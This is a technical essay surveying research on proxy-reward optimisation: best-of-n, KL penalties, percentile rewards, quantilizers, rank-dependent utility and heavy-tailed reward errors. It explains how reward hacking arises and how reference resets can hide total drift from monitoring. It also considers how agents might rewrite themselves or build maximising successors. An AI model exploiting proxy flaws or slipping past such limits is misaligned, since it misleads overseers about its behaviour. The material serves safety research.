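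*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If only responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles and in the top 0.1% are good, the chance of a good response is 20% for best-of-2, falls to 1.4% for best-of-12 and rises to 63% for best-of-1,000. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises.

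The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true rewards to find the best setting. In one test, the researchers made the proxy wrong for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples at random but favours high scores, got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. HedgeTune is limited because it needs true rewards, though developers may be able to afford a small sample from a better but more expensive judge.

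Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the earlier model chooses without regard to reward. Two limits then apply to the gain over the earlier model:

gain ≤ σ√(2K) and gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

K is the divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit explains the square root in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The second means that divergence much beyond ln(pM) brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the second limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

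Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward grew roughly as √(ln M), although ln M without the root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted samples from the earlier model and did not train a new policy, so the slower, less efficient path of reinforcement learning remains untested. Since p is unknown in practice, designers can use the theory to work out how fast the budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

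### Rewarding the percentile

Some training methods replace the reward with the response's percentile under the earlier model. Balashankar and colleagues call this the calibrated reward and define it as the chance that the response beats a fresh sample from the earlier model, counting a tie as half. It contains the same information as the rank measure, and a response at percentile 0.999 scores −log₂(0.001) ≈ 10 bits on that measure.

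Like the rank measure, the percentile depends only on the order of the rewards. It also puts different prompts on one scale, because when ties are negligible, the earlier model's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. By contrast, Balashankar and colleagues found that the same raw score from a typical reward model corresponded to different ranks on different prompts.

In the five-plan example, percentile rewards with β = 0.1 give plan E a probability of 50% and plan D a probability of 48%, whether E is worth 10 or 3.1. Using percentiles therefore protects against a proxy that wildly exaggerates one plan's value, but not against one that ranks bad plans first.

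Percentile rewards limit the likelihood ratio automatically. For a continuous reference and small β, the largest ratio is almost exactly 1/β. Setting β = 0.01 therefore gives a largest ratio of 100 and a divergence of 3.6 nats, nearly the same as best-of-100. Rewarding the logarithm of the percentile instead reproduces best-of-n exactly when β = 1/(n − 1).

Rewarding the rank measure would be much more aggressive than rewarding the percentile. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th adds 0.009 to the percentile but 3.3 bits to the rank measure. If the reward is the rank measure in nats, the weights are (1 − u)^(−1/β). Their total is infinite for β ≤ 1, so no optimal policy exists, and for larger β the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

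A simple way to train toward p* is to adjust the model until β ln [p(y)/p₀(y)] equals r(y) − β ln Z for each example, which requires knowing Z. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with bell-shaped rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. They use percentile rewards instead, for which Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for the widely used method DPO. Balashankar and colleagues report gains of up to 3–8% in how often their trained models beat the earlier model when best-of-n is applied after training, or when an attacker picks the worst of n responses.

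Designers must still estimate the percentiles from samples. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt. With that many, their error bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that every estimated percentile is within 0.14 of its true value. Any response that beats all 100 gets the top score, whether the earlier model produces one that good once in 200 tries or once in a million.

### When the reference moves

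During long training, the penalty can come to dominate and stop further improvement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction-following. When progress stalled or scores on held-out tests fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimiser. One reset restored programming scores after a sharp drop. Over the whole training, the model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

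Each reset also sets the measured divergence back to zero. If every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that m rounds with penalty β have the same effect as one round against the original reference with penalty β/m. The table shows five rounds of the five-plan example with β = 5, starting from the trained-model reference.

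| Round | Probability of plan E | Divergence from this round's reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.23 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 2 | 55% | 0.42 bits | 1.46 bits |
| 3 | 85% | 0.30 bits | 3.10 bits |
| 4 | 96% | 0.10 bits | 3.94 bits |
| 5 | 99% | 0.02 bits | 4.21 bits |

Someone who saw only the third column would conclude that the model had barely changed and, by the last round, had almost stopped changing. But the model now nearly always picks E, so tests of the original model would provide little information about it.

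Developers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original model. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains over several rounds but penalises divergence from the fixed initial model throughout. It also measures that divergence on 170 separate examples every ten steps. The same monitoring would work alongside resets, which would then loosen the limit on divergence without hiding the total.

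Resets may have a benefit besides allowing more change. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led to policies where the reward responds less sharply to small changes, and where the reward model was more accurate. They then got better results across several tasks by penalising that sensitivity directly instead of using a KL penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete words, and it does not rule out the policy settling on a response that the reward model consistently overrates.

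### When developers drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length must move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the basic method it started from. The paper's breakdown of that gain doesn't include removing the penalty, so the result shows that training can succeed without a penalty but not that removing it helped.

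DAPO still has a reference of a sort, the policy that generated the current batch. It stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the token is 1.28 times as likely as under that policy. This slows each update but doesn't limit the total change over training. Even if no batch could raise a probability by more than a factor of 1.28, 28 batches could raise it a thousandfold.

Even without any penalty, reinforcement learning may stay closer to the earlier model than other training does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by reinforcement learning or by copying example answers. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. Divergence from the earlier model, measured only on the new task, predicted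 how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training examples come from. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of good answers that the model already gives, while training on example answers may pull the model toward answers it would rarely give. To test this in the image task, they constructed the set of correct labels closest to the earlier model's answers. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

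By 2026, use of the penalty depended largely on the kind of reward. It remained standard with learned reward models. For tasks with rule-based rewards, Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo had dropped it, partly because it slows training. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model scores the outputs. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works from 2025 that improved performance without the penalty.

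Opinions still differ on whether to remove the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says removal is often unwise because unconstrained training can end in incoherent text. NVIDIA kept a very small penalty of β = 0.0001 and argued that the case for removal applies mainly to models that have not yet learned to write coherent reasoning. These accounts all concern openly described systems, and the leading laboratories may do something different. According to DAPO, OpenAI and DeepSeek left key details out of their reports on reasoning models.

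### Flaws in the earlier model

A limit on how far training can move a model from its earlier version is only as safe as that version. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty can only guarantee that reward hacking will be rare if it was already rare in the reference model and the allowed divergence is small.

Suppose the earlier model shows some bad behaviour once in 1,000 samples. Making the behaviour certain produces only 10 bits of divergence, the same as always picking plan E under the human reference. Raising its frequency to one in two takes 4.0 bits, and raising it to one in ten takes only 0.5. Averaging over prompts can hide the change further, because making the behaviour certain on 1% of prompts adds just 0.1 bits to the average.

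A penalty prevents this only if it is larger than the reward for the behaviour. If the behaviour has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 shows the behaviour 96% of the time. With NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 10 bits is about 0.0007, while the reward for a correct mathematics answer is 1.

Testing is the main protection, and the earlier model is easier to test than human behaviour because developers can sample from it. They can easily draw the roughly 3,000 samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour at least once, though they still need to try the right prompts and recognise the behaviour when it appears. Finding a one-in-a-million behaviour with the same confidence takes about 3 million samples, but 20 bits of optimisation are enough to make that behaviour certain.

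Strengthening the penalty can also prevent the improvement that training is meant to produce. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested two measures of departure from the reference in settings where the desired policy was far from it. Often no single penalty strength both stopped the reward hacking and let the agent learn the desired policy.

When a checker wrongly accepts some answers, the formula for p* predicts that the share of accepted answers that are wrong should stay exactly the same. This is because all accepted answers earn the same reward and keep their original odds relative to one another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny network that answers 64 multiplication questions. Each question has only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability. They had taught the network some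 wrong answers that the checker would accept, and at the start 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

Ordinary training produced shares of wrong answers both above and below the prediction. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. At a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 percentage points on average. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so accepting a wrong answer on one question makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

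This makes some flaws much more urgent to fix than others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the trained networks differed in accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend looking first for wrong answers that the earlier model gives to many different questions.

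## Whether choosing from the top of a reference is a coherent preference

Quantilizers and best-of-n both shift a reference distribution's probability toward the outcomes with the highest proxy utility. Rank-dependent utility, a theory of preferences from economics, has the same structure, because it weights an outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes as well as by its probability. The theory compactly describes what a quantilizer does to its reference. It is also relevant to whether an agent that could change its own design would want to remain a quantilizer.

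### Weighting the probability of doing at least this well

Expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability. But people often buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which suggests they give small chances extra weight. An obvious fix is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p).

Suppose a person weights each amount by the square root of its probability, w(p) = √p. A certain $100 is then worth 100. If the payment drops to $99 whenever a coin lands tails, each amount has a weight of √0.5 = 0.71, and the value rises to 0.71 × 100 + 0.71 × 99 = 141. The person therefore prefers a gamble that is never better than the certain $100 and is worse half the time. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows that every non-decreasing weighting of single probabilities has this fault somewhere, unless it leaves all probabilities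 unchanged. The value jumps when two amounts become equal, because their probabilities are then added before they are weighted instead of being weighted separately.

Handa proposed a theory of this kind in 1977, and the *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out the error, including one from John Quiggin. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that trying to correct Handa's model led to rank-dependent utility, published in 1982. Quiggin's original example is a worker whose wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and who also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million. Each ordinary wage is just as unlikely as the prize, but it seems reasonable to give the prize a different weight.

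The correction is to apply w to the probability of doing at least this well. With outcomes numbered from worst to best and utilities u₁ to uₙ,

value = u₁ + Σ w(P(xₖ or better)) × (uₖ − uₖ₋₁), for k from 2 to n,

where w never decreases, w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The coin-toss gamble is now worth 99 + 0.71 × 1 = 99.71, which is less than 100, as it should be. A dominating gamble has at least as high a chance of reaching every step, so it can never have a lower value.

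Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, independently arrived at the special case in which utility equals the payoff. In that case, w represents all of a person's attitude to risk. Expected utility theory instead leaves the probabilities unchanged and represents attitude to risk through the utilities.

### The weighting functions of quantilizers and best-of-n

Wakker points out that Yaari's value is the ordinary average payoff of a different lottery. If the original lottery pays at least t with probability p, the new one pays at least t with probability w(p). The link to quantilizers follows from their definition.

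Let p be the reference probability of reaching some level of proxy utility. If p is at least q, everything in the top fraction q reaches that level, so the quantilizer is certain to reach it. If p is smaller than q, the quantilizer keeps every action that reaches the level and divides their probabilities by q, so its chance is p/q. Best-of-n reaches the level unless all n samples miss it. The weighting functions are therefore

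- for a quantilizer, w(p) = min(p/q, 1)
- for best-of-n, w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected proxy utility of each method is the rank-dependent value of its reference. The table works this out for the five plans under the human reference.

| Step | Gain in proxy utility | Reference probability of getting that far | Weight, quantilizer with q = 0.05 | Weight, best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 |
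| B to C | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.997 |
| C to D | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.64 |
| D to E | 7 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each gain by its weight and adding the results gives 3.14 for the quantilizer and 2.78 for best-of-20, the averages found earlier. Using the reference probabilities as weights gives 0.91, the average for copying people.

Any procedure that turns one distribution of scores into another has a weighting function exactly when rescaling the scores, without changing their order, gives the same result whether done before or after the procedure. Chambers, Liu and Wang (2024) prove this in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*. Quantilizers and best-of-n pass this test because they use only the order of the scores. Training with an ordinary KL penalty fails it because increasing the reward for plan E makes E more likely, even if the order of the plans stays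 the same.

Training with percentile rewards passes the coherence test when the reference distribution is continuous. Its weighting function is (1 − e^(−p/β)) / (1 − e^(−1/β)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

### Optimistic weights

Both weighting functions are concave, so they rise steeply for small p and then flatten. Wang and Wu (2025) explain in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* that risk aversion instead requires a convex weighting function and a concave utility function. Someone with Yaari's preferences and the quantilizer's weights for q = 0.05 would value a 5% chance of $100 as highly as $100 for certain. With the weights of best-of-20, they would value the same chance at $64.

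Such a person would be absurdly optimistic, because holding the ticket doesn't improve its odds, whereas the quantilizer does improve the odds by sampling only from the top 5%. Its expected proxy utility is the average score in the best few per cent of cases. Banking regulation applies the same calculation to losses, using Expected Shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Chambers and colleagues list Expected Shortfall as a special case of Yaari's theory.

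Lowering q raises a quantilizer's weighting function, min(p/q, 1), or leaves it unchanged, at every level of proxy utility, so the new distribution of proxy utility dominates the old one unless the two are identical. Raising n has the same effect on best-of-n. If one reference dominates another in proxy utility, quantilizing the dominant one with the same q is at least as likely to reach any given level, because w never decreases as p rises.

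Neither result need hold for true utility. When plan E did 1,000 units of hidden harm, lowering q from 1 to 0.05 cut the average true utility from −0.09 to −16.86. Improving the reference can also lower true utility. Suppose 95% of the trades at each of two firms honestly earn $3 million each. At the first firm, the other 5% are blunders that lose $10 million each. At the second, they are frauds that each report a profit of $10 million but really lose $5 million. The second firm's trades dominate the first's in both reported and true profit. But a quantilizer that ranks trades by reported profit with q = 0.05 always trades honestly if its reference is the first firm's trades, and always commits fraud if its reference is the second's.

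### Choosing a gamble or reweighting one

A rank-dependent agent uses its weights to compare the gambles on offer and then takes the best one. If it can have any of the five plans for certain, it takes E, because a certain E is worth 10 whatever the weights are. A quantilizer starts from a single gamble, the reference, and changes that gamble's probabilities. Giving an agent rank-dependent preferences would therefore not restrain it the way quantilizing does.

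It is the developers whose choices resemble those of a rank-dependent agent. If they have fixed q and want a high average proxy utility, they should rank references by the formula above. Suppose one reference always produces plan D, while another produces E 5% of the time and A otherwise. With q = 0.5, the first gives an average of 3 and the second gives 1. With q = 0.05, the first still gives 3, but the second gives 10. The order changes at q = 1/6, so developers who want a high average from a strongly selective quantilizer may prefer a reference that usually produces a bad plan. This reversal cannot happen when one reference dominates the other.

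Quantile maximisers behave quite differently from quantilizers, despite the similar name. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives the conditions under which someone judges every option by a single quantile of its results, such as the median. At the lowest quantile, the agent compares only the worst possible results, and at the highest, only the best. The economist Charles Manski first studied such preferences in 1988. *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) describes the agents in Yaari's theory as using a weighted sum of quantiles. A quantile maximiser puts all the weight on one quantile, while a quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the plain average of the quantiles in the top fraction q.

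An agent that uses a single quantile needs only a ranking of outcomes, so the method works for outcomes such as letter grades or careers. Rostek cites a 2009 proof by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only criteria that use the ranking alone and respect a weak form of dominance.

This offers another way to compare agents without choosing a reference distribution, though someone must still choose a percentile. In the earlier three-outcome example, the steady agent always gets the middle outcome, and the gambler gets the worst or the best by coin toss. The steady agent ranks higher at the median, because Rostek's definition takes the lower value when the probability splits exactly in half, but the gambler ranks higher at the 60th percentile.

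The rule can also ignore severe risks. Someone who maximises the median gives no weight to a 40% chance of disaster. Rostek advises against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters. It also would not restrain an AI system, because choosing E for certain beats the other four plans at every quantile.

### The objection from expected utility

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives the standard objection to any agent that randomises among options it ranks unequally. A mixture can have the highest expected utility only if every option in it does. Otherwise, moving probability from a worse option to a better one would raise the average. With q = 0.05 and the human reference, the quantilizer mixes D and E, so its expected proxy utility is 6.86 units lower than if it always picked E. If it could rewrite its own code and judged the change by the proxy, it would remove the randomness.

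Rank-dependent agents never prefer a dominated option, and always picking E dominates any mixture of D and E. As a preference about proxy utility alone, quantilizing is therefore incoherent under rank-dependent utility too.

The post's reply is that the agent may have good reason to distrust its proxy. Suppose it believes only that the average gap between proxy and true utility, taken over the reference, is at most ε. It judges each strategy by the lowest expected true utility consistent with that belief, as if an adversary had chosen the hidden costs. Taylor's worst-case argument then gives

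guaranteed true utility = expected proxy utility − ε × largest likelihood ratio.

The table applies this to the human reference with ε = 0.1.

| Strategy | Expected proxy utility | Largest likelihood ratio | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick C | 2.00 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Always pick D | 3.00 | 20.4 | 0.96 |
| Always pick E | 10.00 | 1,000 | −90.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.83 |

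The quantilizer mixes C, D and E, and it has a better guarantee than any of the three alone. The objection assumed that a mixture is worth the average of its parts, which is false when the worst case depends on the whole strategy. Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that quantilizing is the best response to this kind of error. An agent that judges strategies by their worst case has no reason to remove its randomness.

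The argument depends on the adversary fixing the hidden costs before the agent draws its action. If the adversary could see the draw first, the average would use each plan's own worst case, and always picking C would be best. Real hidden costs rarely come from an adversary who reacts to a random draw, so the assumption is reasonable for a single decision. One reader of the post was still uneasy that the method needs randomness, and suggested drawing from the worst 10% of possible utility functions instead of considering only the single worst case.

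Different beliefs about the proxy's errors justify different behaviour. If the agent knows that the proxy is wrong by at most a fixed amount on every plan, it should maximise the proxy. The post also considers a limit on the root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more than a limit on the average does. The best strategy then weights each plan's reference probability by how far its proxy utility exceeds a threshold. With a limit of 0.34 and the human reference, the threshold is 2, and the agent picks D 86% of the time and E 14%. The post leaves open which beliefs would justify the exponential weights that a KL penalty produces, though a reader pointed to work that gives a worst-case interpretation of a closely related method.

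We can also describe a quantilizer as a maximiser that may use only strategies with a likelihood ratio of at most 1/q. This description predicts the same choices but implies a different attitude by the agent to its own design. An agent that wants only proxy utility would gain by removing the limit, whereas one that distrusts the proxy would choose a similar limit for itself.

### Buchak's defence and sequences of choices

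Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that rank-dependent preferences, which are common among people, can also be rational. Someone who faces a risky decision only once cannot rely on gains and losses averaging out. Buchak holds that such a person must decide how much weight to give a chance of something better against a guarantee of something acceptable. Utilities and probabilities do not settle that question, so two rational people may answer it differently.

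The main objection is that such an agent may make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose a cautious agent has w(p) = p² and values money in proportion to its amount. The agent gets $30 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent then chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $50.

Before the toss, planning to take the $30 guarantees $30. Planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $30 and a 40% chance of $50, which the agent values at 0.81 × 30 + 0.16 × 20 = $27.50, so it plans to take the $30. But if the coin lands tails, the agent values the gamble at 0.64 × 50 = $32 and changes its mind. If it foresaw this, it would pay $2 in advance to remove the gamble and end up with $28, even though keeping to its plan would have given it $30. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because the toss doesn't change which option it prefers.

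Defenders of rank-dependent utility can reply that a rational agent chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it. Keeping to the plan removes the loss, but the agent must sometimes act against its current preferences because of things that could have happened earlier but didn't.

Buchak's argument does little to justify quantilizers. It could support developers who rank references by a non-linear weighting, but it gives an agent no reason to mix D with E when E is available for certain. The objection from sequences is equally weak against a single quantilized decision, because the quantilizer ranks actions by ordinary expected utility.

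A similar problem affects the agent that distrusts its proxy, because its worst case can change as it learns. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves that such an agent can update its goals in a way that, judged from the start, is at least as good as adopting any other goals later. The update depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else.

Suppose a delivery robot does not know whether its designers care about speed or safety, and judges its policy by whichever of the two has the lower expected score. A coin toss sends it down an empty road or a busy one. The better its policy for the empty road scores on speed, the more it can concentrate on safety on the busy road. The right choice on the busy road therefore depends on what the robot would have done on the empty one. The same is true for a rank-dependent agent that keeps to its plan.

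### What a quantilizer would build

An agent that wants to keep its goals might still build a successor that works differently. *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer fails this test because it may build a maximiser. *Mild optimization* describes quantilizers as a possible step toward stability, because a quantilizer is not as willing as a satisficer to become a maximiser.

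How unwilling a quantilizer is to build a maximiser depends on the reference. Suppose 2% of people in the agent's position would build a maximiser with a proxy utility of 10, another 2% would build a quantilizer with a proxy utility of 3.14, and every other action scores 3 or less. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then builds the maximiser 40% of the time and the quantilizer 40% of the time. With q = 0.02, it always builds the maximiser, since nothing in the procedure favours building another quantilizer.

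A reader of the infrafunctions post replied that a quantilizer is stable in the way that matters if the assumed limit on hidden cost is true. If the average hidden cost of what people do is at most 0.1, and 2% of them would build the maximiser, its hidden cost can be at most 0.1/0.02 = 5. If the maximiser's hidden cost were 1,000, at most 1 in 10,000 people would build it, and the quantilizer with q = 0.05 would build it at most 0.0001/0.05 = 0.2% of the time.

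The same reader thought this moves most of the difficulty into establishing the limit. Simple distributions over policies do not clearly separate policies that create optimisers from the rest, so those policies may fill the top of the ranking. Measuring the average hidden cost directly would mean running the reference policy many times, including its most dangerous behaviour. Another reader suggested a human reference, under which an agent would almost never rewrite its own code, since people cannot do that to themselves. But people can build new agents, and many AI developers train agents to maximise a score as part of their ordinary work.

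## Which measure of departure from the reference to limit

After choosing a reference, designers must still decide how to measure an agent's departure from it. A quantilizer limits the largest likelihood ratio, and KL-penalised training limits the average logarithm of the ratio. A third option is to limit the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio under the reference, minus 1. These measures can differ enormously for the same agent.

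### The one-in-a-billion action

Suppose the reference takes a harmful action once in a billion decisions. An agent takes it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference. The likelihood ratio is 0.01/10⁻⁹ = 10 million for the harmful action and 0.99 for everything else. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats.

A quantilizer with q = 0.86, which drops only the worst 14% of the reference, has the same divergence. But the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

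The gap comes from the logarithm. The KL divergence averages the natural log of the ratio over what the agent does, so a ratio of 10 million, which occurs only 1% of the time, counts as only 16. The average squared ratio over the reference equals the average ratio over what the agent does, with no logarithm, so the same ratio counts as 10 million.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts all three measures on one scale, the Rényi divergence, whose order sets how much weight large ratios get. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared ratio, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. This agent's divergence is 0.15 nats at order 1, 11.5 at order 2 and 16.1 at infinite order.

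A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a largest ratio of 1,000, an average squared ratio of 1,000 and a KL divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. The table shows how much harm an agent could do within each of these limits if the one-in-a-billion action causes a hidden harm of 1,000 and all other actions cause none.

| Limit | Highest probability of the harmful action | Highest average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
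| Largest ratio at most 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| Average squared ratio at most 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| KL divergence at most 6.9 nats | 36.5% | 365 |

Each limit guarantees something different about hidden costs that are never negative:

- If the largest ratio is L, the agent's average hidden cost is at most L × (the reference's average cost).
- If the average squared ratio is S, it is at most √S × √(the reference's average squared cost).
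- If the KL divergence is K nats, it is at most K + ln(the reference's average of e^cost).

The first is Taylor's guarantee, which needs only a low average hidden cost. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves the other two. With chi-squared, designers also need to rule out rare costs so large that their squares dominate the average. KL divergence requires the much stronger assumption that there are no rare costs whose exponentials dominate the average.

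When hidden costs follow a bell curve, the choice of measure hardly matters. A KL limit of 6.9 nats allows the average cost to rise by at most 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for the quantilizer with q = 0.001.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are rare in such a distribution but still occur, whereas a bell curve essentially never produces a value ten standard deviations above the mean. If two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

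In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that KL divergence gives no protection when the proxy's error has a heavy tail under the reference. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) Their construction generalises the one-in-a-billion example. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An agent copies the reference, except that it raises the total probability of errors above t to 10/t. Those errors then add at least 10 to its average proxy reward, whatever t is.

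| Threshold t | Reference probability of a larger error | Agent's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

The KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the proxy gain stays above 10. The same holds for any larger number, so an agent can get arbitrarily high proxy reward within any KL limit. The chi-squared divergence and the largest ratio both grow without bound, so a limit on either would rule these policies out.

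If true utility has a light upper tail, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference cannot achieve much higher true utility than the reference does. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous while true utility is no higher than under the reference. True utility may also be much lower, since the theorem does not limit the harm done by the rare actions.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. They produced the effect deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training program kept adjusting its penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and its proxy reward passed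 a billion.

Capping the reward would have prevented this, because a bounded quantity cannot have a heavy tail. But a cap can introduce other errors. Real financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading agent with capped rewards would treat all losses beyond the cap as equally bad.

### Light-tailed errors

When the tails are light, Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit bounds the proxy reward, and that the gain in proxy reward shrinks to zero as the limit does. If the error is also independent of true utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without bound.

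KL-penalised training multiplies each probability by e^(reward/β). When the reward is utility plus an independent error, this factor is the product of e^(utility/β) and e^(error/β), so the error does not affect how training changes the distribution of utility. If utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its average rises by σ²/β.

Independence between the reward model's errors and true utility is essential. Suppose utility follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large, light-tailed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses, and selecting hard enough brings average utility back to zero. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for bell-shaped errors and bounded true rewards. If the errors vary most at one level of true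 reward, best-of-n converges on that level as n grows, and does worse than random choice if that level is below average.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring inputs found none that would make the theorem's strategy worthwhile. The best input had a probability of about e^(−1,340), so using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only 0.026.

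This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the problem in those two models. It is weaker evidence about errors, since light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. We can also learn little from 16,000 texts about events with a probability of one in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because of errors that depend on utility, not heavy tails.

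Gui and colleagues looked for the failure directly in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers had a smaller share of correct ones than the full set in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one of these, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. Light-tailed scores on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee safety on a different task.

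### Coverage and the chi-squared method

A limit on departure also restricts how much good an agent can do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this through coverage, the average likelihood ratio of an ideal policy to the reference. If 2% of the reference's answers are good and the ideal policy chooses only among those, the ratio is 50. A lower ratio means better coverage, because the reference already does more of what the ideal policy would do.

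They prove that no method of selecting answers can guarantee a shortfall from the ideal below

¼ × √coverage × ε,

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference's answers. With a coverage of 50 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall can be at least 0.018 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited computing power.

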